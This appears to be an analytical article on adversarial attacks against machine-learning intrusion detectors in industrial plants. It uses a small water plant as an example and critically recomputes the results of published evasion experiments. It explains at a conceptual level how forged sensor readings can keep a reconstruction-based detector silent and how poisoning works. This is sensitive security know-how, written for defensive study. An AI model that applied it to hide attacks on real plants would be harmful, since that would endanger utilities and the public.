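# Does machine learning add an attack vector to industrial intrusion detection? The argument and its threat models

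## What does an intrusion detector do in an industrial plant, and what would it mean to attack it?

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that run a physical process such as water treatment or power distribution. ICS form the main part of operational technology (OT), the wider class of hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. The 2023 OT security guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also counts building automation, transport systems and physical access control as OT. An intrusion detection system (IDS) watches a plant's network traffic or process data and raises an alarm when the data look like an attack. Engineers wrote the alarm rule themselves in older designs, whereas a learned detector uses machine learning to fit the rule to data. Papers on learned detectors often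 open by warning that the detector itself adds an attack vector, meaning a route or method by which an attacker can cause harm.

*Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Umer and Jilani, 2022) lists attacks on industrial plants going back to 2001, when a former employee attacked the Maroochy water services, spilling a large quantity of sewage into a local park. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) describes how Stuxnet, the malware that hit an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, changed the speed of the centrifuges and falsified the sensor readings that would have revealed the change. The same paper explains that falsifying readings is feasible because many field devices are decades old and support neither authentication nor encryption, so researchers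 usually assume that an attacker with local access to the network can read the traffic, send commands to actuators and forge sensor values.

### A small water plant

Suppose a small plant supplies water to a town. River water enters a raw-water tank through a motorised inlet valve. A dosing pump adds chemicals, and a transfer pump lifts the treated water to an elevated tank, from which it flows to the houses. The three most important sensors measure the level in the raw-water tank, the inflow and the outflow.

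Two programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are rugged computers, each run one part of the process, using sensor readings to control actuators. PLC 1 reads the tank level, opens the inlet valve when the level drops below a low mark and closes it when the level reaches a high mark. PLC 2 runs the two pumps. Both report to the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects the readings and shows them to the operators. A database called a historian stores past readings. The business network handles billing and planning.

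Researchers in this field often use Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a scaled-down test plant in Singapore. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes it as having an output of five gallons a minute and six stages, from raw-water intake through dosing, ultrafiltration, dechlorination and reverse osmosis to distribution. One network in SWaT links the sensors and actuators to the PLCs, and a separate network links the PLCs to each other.

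Engineers commonly sort such equipment by the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from the machinery up to the office. The table shows where the example plant's equipment falls in the version of the model used in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in six other countries.

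| Purdue level | Equipment in the example plant | Function |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Level sensor, two flow meters, inlet valve, dosing pump, transfer pump | Measure and move the water |
| 1, local controllers | PLC 1 and PLC 2 | Run the control logic |
| 2, local supervisory | SCADA server, operators' screens | Collect and display readings |
| 3, site-wide supervisory | Historian | Store readings for later analysis |
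| 4 and 5, enterprise and business | Office computers | Billing, purchasing, planning |

Some papers divide the layers differently. *Topology analysis with GPML for detection of cyberattacks in Water Distribution Networks* (2026), for instance, uses three layers and puts the historian in the same one as the SCADA server.

### Where the detector sits

A network-level detector examines traffic between machines. In the example plant, it would receive copies of the packets sent between the PLCs and the SCADA server. Umer and Jilani list quantities that such detectors compute from packets: header fields, bits per packet, connections per second, the responses that follow a command, and counts of short byte sequences in the payload. Such a detector has a good chance of noticing an unknown laptop that opens a connection to PLC 1, but a much poorer chance of noticing a well-formed "open valve" command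 that comes from the right machine at the wrong moment.

A process-level detector checks whether sensor readings and actuator states fit the physical process. It typically takes its data from the SCADA server or the historian. If a tank's level is falling while its inlet valve is open and its transfer pump is off, something is wrong, even if the network packets look normal. The same detector can't detect an intruder who copies files without affecting the process. Umer and Jilani found that most detectors for ICS adopted the network approach from office IT. They noted less work at the process level, where every plant has different components and functions, though that work was growing when they wrote.

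The point in the plant from which a process-level detector takes its readings matters a good deal. Suppose an attacker sits on the link between PLC 1 and the SCADA server. PLC 1 holds the true level, nearly full, while the SCADA server and the historian receive "half full". A detector that draws on the historian then judges a plant that does not exist. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) includes test scenarios of exactly this sort, in which the supervisory records look benign and the control-level records keep the attack values. In its other scenarios the false value reaches the PLC itself. The PLC then acts on it, and the consequences do appear in the historian. (The researchers made these records by inserting attack data into normal SWaT recordings, so they illustrate what can diverge and are no evidence of how often it does.)

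Detectors can also run on the plant's controllers. CISA notes that some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models to detect anomalies locally. *A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers* (2025) describes a detector on the PLC that raises alarms and also installs firewall rules to contain floods of traffic. It is less usual for a detector to intervene in this way. In the arrangement Umer and Jilani describe, the detector reports to plant engineers, who decide what to do. If an attacker defeats a detector of this more usual kind, the immediate effect is that the engineers don't get a warning.

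### Three kinds of decision rule

The oldest kind of detector applies a rule that a person wrote. Some rules describe an attack, using a known malicious byte pattern called a signature. Others describe correct operation, such as "if the inlet valve is open and the transfer pump is off, the level must rise" or "the tank never holds more than 1,100 litres". Umer and Jilani note that signatures raise few false alarms but miss attacks nobody has catalogued. Rules about correct operation can catch a new attack, but they depend on manuals that may be inaccurate and on machinery that ages. In one of Umer and Jilani's cases, the vendor's specification for a tank in a water treatment plant gave 1,100 litres as the upper bound, and the PLCs' control logic contained that number, but the tank never went above 900 litres in the recorded data.

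A reading of 1,000 litres would therefore pass the written rule, while a detector fitted to the recordings might flag it. It isn't obvious which is right, because the 900-litre ceiling could be a real physical limit or just reflect how operators ran the plant during the recording. In the second case, the first unusual but harmless day will set off the alarm.

A supervised classifier, the second kind, is trained on examples that someone has labelled "attack" or "harmless". Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels, and the model then labels each new sample. As Erba and colleagues remark, it is hard to collect attack samples from a running plant without damaging it, and a classifier trained only on past attacks may well miss a new one. PETRAS's *Machine Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, deployment guidance for industry from a British research centre, recommends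 semi-supervised and unsupervised detectors as the first choice because they can respond to attacks that nobody has labelled. Designers can also combine approaches, as in the PLC-based framework of 2025, which couples a semi-supervised classifier with a supervised one.

Reconstruction-based detectors, which Erba and colleagues attacked, need no examples of attacks for training. Engineers record the plant in normal operation and train a neural network, often an autoencoder, to reproduce the readings it receives. The network takes the readings from the last several time steps and predicts each current one. Because it was trained only on normal data, its predictions should be close when the plant runs normally and poor when it does not. PETRAS says that such a detector first requires a dataset free of anomalies, which an operator can't easily guarantee for a plant that an intruder may already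 have entered.

### The reconstruction rule, worked through

For $n$ sensors, let $r_i$ be the reading that the detector receives from sensor $i$ and $v_i$ the value that the network predicts for it. The detector computes the mean of the squared errors,

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - v_i)^2,$$

and raises an alarm when $\varepsilon$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$.

In the example plant, the readings from all three sensors are scaled to run from 0 to 1 so that litres and litres per second carry comparable weight. Suppose an attacker forces the inlet valve open, and the inflow and outflow readings each differ from their predictions by 0.1 while the tank level differs by 0.5. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.25, and their mean is 0.09. With a threshold of 0.04, the detector raises the alarm. Nearly all of the error comes from the level sensor, so an attacker who could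 falsify its reading might keep the alarm silent while the tank overflowed.

The detector that Erba and colleagues used as their main target sets the threshold $\theta$ at the 99.5th percentile of the errors on the training data, so one normal time step in 200 lies above it. In a plant that records a reading every second, that is 432 time steps a day. To reduce that number, the detector averages $\varepsilon$ over a window of recent time steps and compares the average with the threshold.

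The averaging delays the alarm. Suppose the window covers three steps and the first two errors are 0.01, then an attack begins and the error jumps to 0.09. The average is about 0.037, just under the threshold, so no alarm sounds. At the next step the error is 0.09 again, the average rises to 0.063 and the alarm sounds. In one of the two datasets that Erba and colleagues used, the sensors report every fifteen minutes and the window covers three readings, so a one-step delay leaves an attack on the water system undetected for fifteen minutes.

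### How researchers score a detector

Each time step is a sample, and each sample falls into one of four groups. Attack samples that the detector flags are true positives (TP), and attack samples that it misses are false negatives (FN). Harmless samples that it flags are false positives (FP), and harmless samples that it does not flag are true negatives (TN).

- Recall, $TP/(TP+FN)$, is the share of attack samples that the detector flags.
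- Precision, $TP/(TP+FP)$, is the share of flagged samples that really are attacks.
- F1, $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$, combines these two into one number, which is low if either of them is low.
- The false alarm rate, $FP/(FP+TN)$, is the share of harmless samples that the detector flags. Many papers call it the false positive rate.

Erba and colleagues report the precision, recall and false alarm rate of their target detector before any attempt to deceive it. On BATADAL, simulated data from a water distribution network, precision was 0.90, recall 0.60 and the false alarm rate 0.01. On WADI, data from a real test installation in Singapore, precision was 0.77, recall 0.68 and the false alarm rate again 0.01. F1 works out to 0.72 on both datasets, so it doesn't show that false alarms were far more common, relative to true ones, on WADI than on BATADAL.

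Experiments on attacking detectors report how far recall falls, and recall here starts at 0.60 and 0.68, so the detector already missed about a third or more of the attack samples when nobody was trying to fool it. Recall is also measured over samples rather than whole attacks. A recall of 0.68 could mean that the detector flags part of every attack, which would be good enough for an operator, or that it flags two thirds of the attacks completely and misses the others entirely.

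Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are in the test data. The WADI test data contain 15 attacks in two days of operation, and the published figures imply that roughly one sample in twenty belongs to an attack. The published accuracy of 0.97 is therefore only slightly better than the 0.95 or so that a detector would score by never raising an alarm. No working plant faces seven attacks a day. If the same detector ran in the example plant, with one reading per second, on a day with a single ten-minute attack, it would flag 408 of the 600 attack samples and 858 of the 85,800 harmless ones. Its precision would drop from 0.77 to 0.32. On a day without an attack, every flagged sample would be false. Consecutive samples merge into fewer alarms than these counts suggest, but the direction of the change is clear. CISA tells operators to compare the expected false positives with the base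 rate of true ones, and warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to human error.

### Attacks on the learned part

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learned models and of defences against them. The field has names for several things an attacker might do to the plant's detector.

Evasion changes the input of a trained model so that the model makes a mistake. Against a network-level detector, the attacker alters the traffic. Against a process-level detector, the attacker falsifies the readings it receives while disturbing the physical process. Erba and colleagues call this a concealment attack. The evasion only hides the disturbance, which is a separate attack.

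Poisoning corrupts the model's training data. An attacker who tampers with the plant during the "normal" recording might cause the detector to classify similar tampering as normal later. The opportunity can recur when operators update the model, which PETRAS advises them to do as the process changes, training on fresh data from the field where feasible.

Model extraction means building a working copy of the model, usually by sending it inputs and recording its outputs. The attacker can then practise attacks on the copy.

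Papers also label attackers by what they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows it fully, a grey-box attacker partly and a black-box attacker not at all, but the exact definitions vary. A scheme that Erba and colleagues take from earlier work lists four things an attacker may know: the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of all four, and a grey-box attacker has approximations of them. Erba and colleagues base their own distinction on only the learning algorithm and trained parameters. Their white-box attacker knows the exact model and its thresholds. Their black-box attacker knows neither, but knows that the detector uses deep learning or, as the paper says elsewhere, that it is reconstruction-based. This attacker also can't send test queries, which some black-box attacks in other fields rely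 on, because a failed query in a plant might raise the alarm.

A black-box attacker is not necessarily weak, because the label doesn't describe how much access the attacker has. In the least restricted version of the experiments, the black-box attacker reads and rewrites every sensor value on its way to the SCADA server. In the example plant, an attacker in that position would control everything the operators see without knowing anything about the detector's parameters.

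### Vector, surface, vulnerability, threat model

A learned detector is claimed to be an additional attack vector, but authors switch between "attack vector" and related terms. Official definitions help only partly. NIST's *Glossary* collects terms from NIST publications and other US government sources, but cautions readers not to treat most of its entries as "official" or "preferred".

NIST's *attack surface* entry defines an attack surface as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. There is much less agreement on what a vulnerability is. NIST's *vulnerability* entry gives more than a dozen definitions, including "a weakness that can be exploited or triggered to produce an adverse effect" and the broader "the inability to withstand adversity". The *Attack Vector* entry in the IADC Lexicon, the drilling industry's glossary,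 uses the definition from the international standard ISO/IEC 27032, which is a "path or means by which an attacker can gain access" to a computer or server in order to do harm.

A threat model is a document or an analysis, not a property of the plant. It states what the defender is protecting and from whom, what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and what follows if the attack succeeds. NIST's *threat modeling* entry calls threat modeling a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and the defence side of a system. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016) describes it in almost the same words. The guide is a draft that NIST still listed as awaiting completion in January 2025.

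In the example plant, the unauthenticated link between PLC 1 and the SCADA server is an attack vector that existed before the detector was installed. The detector's data feed, its store of training data and the machine it runs on are new points on the attack surface. The set of false readings that the trained network would accept as normal is a vulnerability, which is also new in the sense that the network is new. An attacker who evades the detector exploits this vulnerability through the existing attack vector.

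Whether evasion is an "additional attack vector" depends on the definition. If a vector is any route or method by which an attacker can cause harm, evasion counts as a method, and the claim is nearly true by definition. Under the ISO wording, evasion does not count, because forging a reading for the detector doesn't give the attacker access to anything they couldn't already reach. CISA's guidance contains both usages. It warns that AI may create "new attack surfaces and vulnerabilities", especially where it brings remotely accessible paths exposed to the internet, and elsewhere it names adversarial inputs and data poisoning as "AI-specific attack vectors".

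The narrow sense plainly applies to the internet-exposed path. If the vendor maintains the detector through a permanent remote connection, an intruder has a new way into the plant, whether the detector uses a neural network or a list of written rules. CISA recommends pushing data out of the OT network without giving the AI system persistent access back into it. A detector behind such a one-way link can still fail to raise an alarm, but an intruder can't use it to reach the valves.

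The operator cares about added risk, which is the risk to the plant with the learned detector minus the risk without it, all else being equal. A new vulnerability alone doesn't determine whether the added risk is positive or negative. If evasion only silences the alarm on the overflowing tank, the plant is about as safe as it was before it had a detector. It is worse off if the operators had stopped checking the tank themselves, and CISA lists such overreliance among the risks of bringing AI into OT.

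## How is the claim made, and what did the paper that states it show?

Anthi, Williams and colleagues at Cardiff University and Airbus make the claim in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems* (2020). They write that the introduction of learned detectors "has also created an additional attack vector", since the models themselves "may also be subject to cyber attacks", but they cite no source for this. The idea goes back at least to 2006, when it was narrower and easier to defend.

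### How the wording developed

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) used a network IDS as their running example. They pointed out that replacing hand-written rules with learned ones could let an adversary "mis-train" the system. Their first concern was poisoning, which is a new danger because hand-written rules have no training data to corrupt.

They classified attacks by whether the attacker influences the training or only explores the finished model, whether the attacker wants to get one particular intrusion past the detector or any intrusion, and whether the result is missed intrusions or so many errors that the detector becomes unusable. An attacker who makes the detector unusable may get an administrator to switch it off.

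Barreno and colleagues used "attack" only for something done to the learner, and called a break-in to the protected computers an "intrusion". In their terms, a learned detector gives attackers a new target. Whether it also gives intruders a new way into the plant is a separate question, but the phrase "attack vector" covers both. The researchers also chose not to discuss how network events become the numbers a model receives, which left open whether an attacker who knows which numbers would fool the model can produce them.

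A later paper by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues used the same taxonomy to guide attacks on SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial machine learning*, described an emerging field and discussed the factors in each application that limit what an adversary can do, as well as the limits on what an adversary can know about the algorithm, the features and the data. Anthi and colleagues cite both the 2006 and the 2011 paper for their classification of attacks under "four primary vectors". They use "vector" there to mean a dimension for sorting attacks, but in their abstract they use it to mean a route of attack.

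Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) had meanwhile studied the subject in water treatment, in *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain*. Using recorded SWaT data and assuming an attacker with perfect knowledge of both the detector and the process, they hid a tank overflow from a neural network. They acknowledge that this attacker is very strong, and they argue that an attacker model for a plant should say how freely the attacker can choose when to strike and whether the attack must also fool a person watching the screens. Anthi and colleagues cite this work as preliminary, and their own description of the attacker covers neither point.

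The Cardiff sentence reappeared nearly unchanged five years later in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) write that the emergence of learned detectors "has opened up a new attack vector", because attackers can now attack the trained models too. The neighbouring sentences also resemble those in the earlier paper, from the "blind spots" among training examples to late detection, information leakage and financial loss. Their reference list does not include Anthi and colleagues. These similarities are a reason not to treat the two papers as independent findings.

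Cary and Cebul (2020) make the claim more cautiously in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a policy report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They say that attacking the machine-learning applications in industrial systems "may yield a new vector of attack". These applications include intrusion detectors and software that predicts maintenance and optimises production. Cary and Cebul don't cite the Cardiff paper, and their evidence that such detectors can be fooled comes from Erba and colleagues. CISA's 2025 guidance uses "AI-specific attack vectors" as an established category, without arguing for it.

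### The argument in five premises

Anthi and colleagues warn that an attacker who gets past the detector could delay detection, which could lead to damaged infrastructure, financial loss "and even loss of life". The argument from a fooled model to that outcome depends on five premises.

1. Plants adopt learned detectors.
2. An attacker can fool a learned model by altering its input.
3. The attacker can deliver the altered input to the detector in a working plant, and the underlying attack still does its work.
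4. When the detector stays silent, the operators respond later than they otherwise would.
5. The delay leads to damage.

In the small water plant, this would mean that the company installs a detector, an attacker forces the inlet valve open and forges the level readings, the detector accepts the forgeries, and the operators find out only after the tank has flooded the pump room. If any of these steps fails, the detector may still be easy to fool, but that alone wouldn't lead to the flood.

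The table shows how four of the sources treat each premise.

| Premise | Barreno and colleagues | Anthi and colleagues | Mustafa and colleagues | Cary and Cebul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adoption | Cite research proposals | List 23 research papers | Assert | Cite a market forecast and one product |
| 2. Models can be fooled | Argue, with a mathematical model | Test | Assert, without the matching test | Cite Erba and colleagues |
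| 3. Delivery in a plant | Leave aside | Assume | Assume | Argue, and stress the difficulty |
| 4. Delayed response | Do not discuss | Assume | Assume | Argue |
| 5. Damage | Do not discuss | Assume | Assume | Argue from past incidents |

Calling the attack vector "additional" requires comparing a plant that has a learned detector with the same plant using another detector or none. None of the five premises includes that comparison, so a reader could accept all five and still not know whether installing the detector made the plant less safe.

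### The power-system experiment

The data in the Cardiff experiment come from a scaled-down power system that Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory built for research. It has two generators and four relays, each of which opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault, whether the fault is real or faked. Each row of the dataset holds 128 numbers. Four synchrophasor units, which measure the electrical waves on the grid against a common clock, supply 116 of them. The other 12 come from logs and include alerts from Snort, a conventional intrusion detector with written rules, so the learned detector takes another detector's alarms as input.

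Of the 78,377 rows, 55,663 (about 71%) are malicious and 22,714 are benign. Anthi and colleagues list five kinds of attack: short-circuit faults, line maintenance, injected commands that open a breaker, changed relay settings and injected false data. The first two don't look like attacks, because the paper describes a short-circuit fault simply as a short in a power line, and line maintenance means that someone disables relays to work on the line. The dataset also covers ordinary disturbances and control actions, and Anthi and colleagues count "natural events" as benign, so they most likely listed all the dataset's scenarios as attacks. In that case the scores are unaffected, because the labels came with the data. But if rows of routine maintenance were labelled malicious, the detector was partly learning to flag maintenance as an attack.

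Anthi and colleagues randomly assigned 60% of the rows to the training set and 40% to the test set. They chose a model using ten-fold cross-validation, which trains a model on nine tenths of the data, scores it on the remaining tenth, and repeats this until every tenth has been used for scoring. They dropped two candidates that were still training after about two days. Random Forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, had the highest F1 at 0.93, followed by J48, a single decision tree, at 0.87.

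They then generated adversarial samples with the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), a method from image recognition. JSMA calculates how strongly each input feature moves a neural network's output towards one answer or the other, then changes the most influential features until the answer flips. The attacker in the experiment doesn't know which model the plant uses, and JSMA needs derivatives, which a decision tree doesn't have. Anthi and colleagues therefore ran JSMA on a substitute neural network and relied on transfer, the tendency of samples that fool one model to fool another.

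Anthi and colleagues altered every malicious row in the test set, left the benign rows alone and ran the two trained detectors on the mixture. They repeated this over a grid of settings that control how many features change and by how much. In what they call a grey-box attack, the attacker has the full dataset and knows all the features but not the model. The preprint does not specify the attacker's job, motive or position in the plant.

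### Recomputing the scores

The preprint's main result is that F1 fell by 16 percentage points for Random Forest and by 20 for J48. This F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the malicious and benign classes, weighted by the number of rows in each class.

The published confusion matrices, which count correct and incorrect answers for each class, make it possible to check this. Under the most damaging setting, Random Forest flagged 12,630 of the 22,362 malicious rows and 6,149 of the 8,989 benign ones. F1 is 0.614 for the malicious class and 0.263 for the benign class. Malicious rows make up 71.3% of the test set, so the weighted score is

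$$0.713 \times 0.614 + 0.287 \times 0.263 \approx 0.51.$$

The same calculation gives 0.46 for J48. The stated scores before the attack were 0.67 for Random Forest and 0.66 for J48, so the stated falls of 16 and 20 points are correct. However, the text gives Random Forest's score under attack as 0.57, which matches neither the matrix nor the stated fall and is probably a typo for 0.51.

The confusion matrix for the unaltered test set can't be right. It counts 47,026 rows of data, while the matrices for the test set under attack count 31,351. A 60/40 split of the data gives exactly those two sizes, so the first matrix matches the size of the training set. Its weighted F1 is about 0.88, close to J48's cross-validation score of 0.87, so it looks like a cross-validation result placed in the wrong table.

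A more serious problem is that both detectors were already performing badly on the test data before any attack. Random Forest scored 0.93 in cross-validation but 0.67 on unaltered test data, and J48 fell from 0.87 to 0.66. With a random split, the test rows should resemble the training rows, so the two scores should be close. Instead, both detectors lost more between cross-validation and the clean test (26 and 21 points) than they lost to the attack. Anthi and colleagues don't explain why. The test values they print appear to be on a scale from 0 to 1, which decision trees don't need, so they may have scaled or formatted the two sets differently when preparing the test data for JSMA, though this is a guess.

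Random Forest flagged 68% of the benign rows as malicious and J48 flagged 59%, although nobody had altered those rows. A detector that calls every row malicious would score a weighted F1 of 0.59 on this test set, only 0.08 below Random Forest's score on clean data.

Recall and the false alarm rate are more informative than weighted F1 here. The preprint has no usable confusion matrix for the clean test, but recall can be worked out. The benign rows are the same before and after the attack, so the detector should classify them the same way both times. If it does, Random Forest must flag about 84% of the unaltered malicious rows to reach its stated clean score of 0.67. For J48 the figure is about 76%. The table compares these estimates with the figures from the journal version.

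| | Preprint, Random Forest | Preprint, J48 | Journal, Random Forest | Journal, J48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 in cross-validation | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| F1 on the clean test | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| F1 under the most damaging attack shown, recomputed | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| F1 of the better detector with no model | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Recall on the clean test | about 84% | about 76% | 54% | 56% |
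| Recall under that attack | 56% | 45% | 34% | 27% |
| False alarm rate | 68% | 59% | 38% | 42% |

Measured by recall, the attack did more damage than the headline result suggests. In the preprint, Random Forest lost about 27 points and J48 about 31. After the alteration, both detectors flagged malicious rows less often than harmless ones. Changes computed on a neural network thus carried over to two tree-based detectors that the attacker had never seen. This supports premise 2, at least in feature space (edits to the numbers a model receives, as opposed to the signals behind them).

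But the same figures undermine premise 4. A missed alarm delays the response only if operators would have acted on the alarm. No operators would keep investigating alarms from a detector that flags two out of three harmless rows. They would turn it off or learn to ignore it, so an attacker would gain very little by evading it.

### How strong was the attack?

The headline drops in score come from the worst settings in the grid. At most settings, Random Forest's F1 rose, meaning the altered attacks had become easier to detect. In one of the preprint's two Random Forest matrices, recall under attack is 95%, higher than on clean data. J48's score fell at most settings but rose at a few.

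An attacker who picked a setting at random would therefore have been more likely to help Random Forest than to hurt it. To pick the best setting, the attacker needs feedback from the target or from a good stand-in for it. It seems plausible that an attacker with the whole dataset could get that feedback by training several likely detectors and trying settings on them. The experiment doesn't test this, because Anthi and colleagues chose the most damaging settings after seeing how the real targets responded.

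Their example of an altered row raises another doubt. At the weakest setting, a voltage angle of 0.764515 becomes 0.765000, and a frequency change of 0.361399 becomes 0.361000. All four new values in the example are the old ones rounded to three significant figures. The journal version has a similar example in which a medium setting gives the same rounded values as the weakest one, so in these examples the weak and medium settings only rounded the data.

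The rounding matters because a decision tree compares each feature with an exact threshold, and rounding can push a row onto the other side. The experiment has no control in which the rows are only rounded, so some of the measured effect, in either direction, may come from how the software wrote the numbers to a file. At the strongest setting, the same voltage angle goes to 1.000, apparently the top of its scale, so rounding can't explain the whole effect.

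### The journal version

In *Adversarial attacks on machine learning cybersecurity defences in Industrial Control Systems*, Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2021) changed the experiment. They balanced the training data at 13,725 rows per class and cut the malicious rows in the test set so that benign rows outnumbered them. The reported drops in F1 shrank from 16 and 20 points to 6 and 11, but the sentence about the additional attack vector and the warning about loss of life did not change.

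The new test set suits the purpose better because most of its rows show normal operation, as they would in a plant, although 29% are still attacks. The false alarm rates dropped to 38% and 42%, but recall on clean data also dropped, to 54% and 56%, so these detectors missed nearly half of the malicious rows with no adversary present. J48 scored 0.60 and Random Forest 0.61 on this test set, where a detector that never raised an alarm would score 0.60.

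The tables contain new errors. The text gives 3,560 malicious test rows, but the matrices contain 3,596. The benign counts for Random Forest in the clean matrices also appear under J48 in the attacked ones, and vice versa. As printed, both attacked matrices give an F1 of 0.53. With the benign counts swapped back, Random Forest has an F1 of 0.55, as the text states, and J48 has 0.51. J48's F1 therefore falls by 9 points, and neither reading gives the stated 11.

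Even so, the effect remains, with recall falling by 20 points for Random Forest and by 29 for J48. These figures don't have to be inferred, because the journal version prints the clean matrices. The journal version is the better evidence for premise 2, and it also shows that the headline measure depends little on whether the detector works at all.

The journal version also identifies the attacker as the plant's chief network engineer, an insider who has administrator access to the local network, holds the dataset and knows the features, but does not know the detector's exact configuration. The engineer wants to find a way past the detector, either to do further damage later or to pass the knowledge to competitors who could use it to harm the company. This role makes the attacker's access to the data more plausible, but it makes the evasion harder to explain, because a chief network engineer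 could presumably interfere with the detector in simpler ways.

### Retraining on the altered samples

Anthi and colleagues also tested adversarial training, a defence that adds adversarial samples to the training data. In the preprint, they took a random 20% of the altered rows from each detector's most damaging setting, added them to the training set and retrained the detector. They report F1 scores of 0.76 for Random Forest and 0.80 for J48 on altered data, improvements of 2 and 11 points.

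Those improvements make sense only when measured against the best scores before retraining. The matrices for the settings that had helped the detectors give 0.74 for Random Forest and 0.69 for J48, exactly 2 and 11 points below the scores after retraining. The comparison doesn't show whether retraining helps in the settings where the attack had harmed detection, which is where a defence has to work. The journal version explicitly compares its results with the highest earlier scores. It leaves the most damaging settings out of the evaluation, which is reasonable because samples from them had gone into the training data.

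Two other features of the test may make the defence look better than it is. Every setting starts from the same malicious rows, so a retrained detector may have been trained on near-copies of its test rows. Neither version gives confusion matrices after retraining, so readers cannot tell whether F1 rose because the detectors caught more attacks or raised fewer false alarms. The journal version used a more careful method, retraining on ten separate 10% samples and averaging the results, but it reports the same pair of scores, 0.76 and 0.80, on a test set with a very different mix of classes.

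According to the abstracts, the improvement demonstrates the detectors' "robustness towards such attacks". The closing section is more guarded and includes the caveat that a defender can hardly anticipate every kind of adversarial attack.

### The 2025 paper

Mustafa and colleagues also used JSMA with a substitute neural network, this time on SWaT. They generated 112,480 adversarial samples from recorded attacks, added them to 410,400 rows of normal operation and trained three new detectors on the mixture. They then tested these detectors on the original recorded attacks. They report a significant fall in the detection rate when an IDS encounters their adversarial samples, which would be a second test of premise 2. But they never tested an already trained detector on those samples, so the experiment can't show such a fall.

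The paper does test whether adversarial samples can replace real attacks in training. They clearly can't for one of the three detectors, Random Forest, which caught none of the 53,900 attack rows. Its accuracy was still 88%, the same as that of a detector that never raises an alarm, because 88% of the test rows are normal. A single decision tree caught 46 attack rows in its average run and 31,973 in its best. The strongest detector used gradient boosting, a method that combines many small trees. It caught about 63% of the attack rows with no false alarms, and the 95% accuracy reported in the abstract is its result.

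The tables report recall of 0.99 or 1.0 for all three because Mustafa and colleagues compute recall for the normal rows. A reader who takes recall in its usual sense would conclude that Random Forest caught every attack, when it caught none. The abstract also describes the test attacks as data "not used during training". This is true only of the unaltered rows, because the adversarial training samples were made from the same attack recording.

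### Adoption, delivery, delay and damage

The other premises have weaker support. On adoption, Anthi and colleagues list 23 earlier papers by dataset and algorithm, which is evidence that researchers build learned detectors but gives little indication of how many plants run them. Cary and Cebul cite an IBM asset-management product that includes anomaly detection, and an estimate that the market for AI solutions and industrial automation would reach $17.6 billion in 2021. That market covers far more than intrusion detection, and neither source counts the plants that use learned detectors.

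The Cardiff experiment is least realistic in how the altered data reaches the detector. The altered rows existed only in a file. To produce them in a working power system, an attacker would have to rewrite measurements from several instruments on their way to the detector. Depending on which columns the method had chosen, the attacker might also have to rewrite the relay logs and Snort alerts. Nobody checked whether an altered row describes a possible state of the power system.

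No one checked whether the altered attack would still work, either. In the data-injection scenario, the attacker imitates a fault by sending false values for current and voltage. If evading the detector means changing those same values, they may no longer look like a fault. An attacker could avoid this problem by sending one set of values to the detector and another to the rest of the system, but that requires more access than a copy of the dataset provides.

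Cary and Cebul pay more attention to how an attack would be delivered than the papers with experiments do. They describe an attacker who first breaks into the office network, then moves into the industrial one and studies the process there, which has taken as long as seven months in past operations. They also distinguish evasion from two other ways attackers can use machine learning: modelling the plant from stolen historian data to rehearse an attack, and generating false readings that mislead the controllers. Neither of these requires the plant to have a learned detector, so neither supports the claim that such a detector adds risk.

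Cary and Cebul argue that anyone who wants to destroy equipment must both manipulate the process and keep the defenders from responding in time. Silencing the detector helps delay the response. So does making it raise so many false alarms that operators stop listening, which reflects an earlier concern of Barreno and colleagues that errors could make a detector useless. Cary and Cebul cite the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where many simultaneous alarms obscured what was happening. The accident supports the general point about overloaded operators, but it doesn't show how much later a control room reacts when one detector among several sources of information stays silent.

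Their incidents also show how uncertain the last step is. The malware that blacked out Kyiv in 2016 tried and failed to disable protection features in the grid, and the power came back within hours with no lasting damage. At a Saudi oil and gas plant in 2017, an error in the attackers' own code made the safety system shut the plant down before they could damage anything. The attackers didn't have to evade a learned detector in either account, and both outcomes depended on equipment that the detector doesn't control. Some of that equipment is out of an intruder's reach. For example, a mechanical relief valve with no network connection opens when the pressure is too high, whatever the detector reports.

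## What do threat models built on the claim include?

Researchers who attack learned detectors usually describe the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal is what the attacker wants the detector to do, which in most papers is to label an attack harmless. Knowledge is what the attacker has learned about the detector, and capability is what the attacker can change or observe. For the small water plant, a threat model might describe an intruder who wants to open the inlet valve without setting off an alarm, knows that the detector uses packet timing but not how the company trained it, and can send packets from one infected computer.

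### Where the three headings come from

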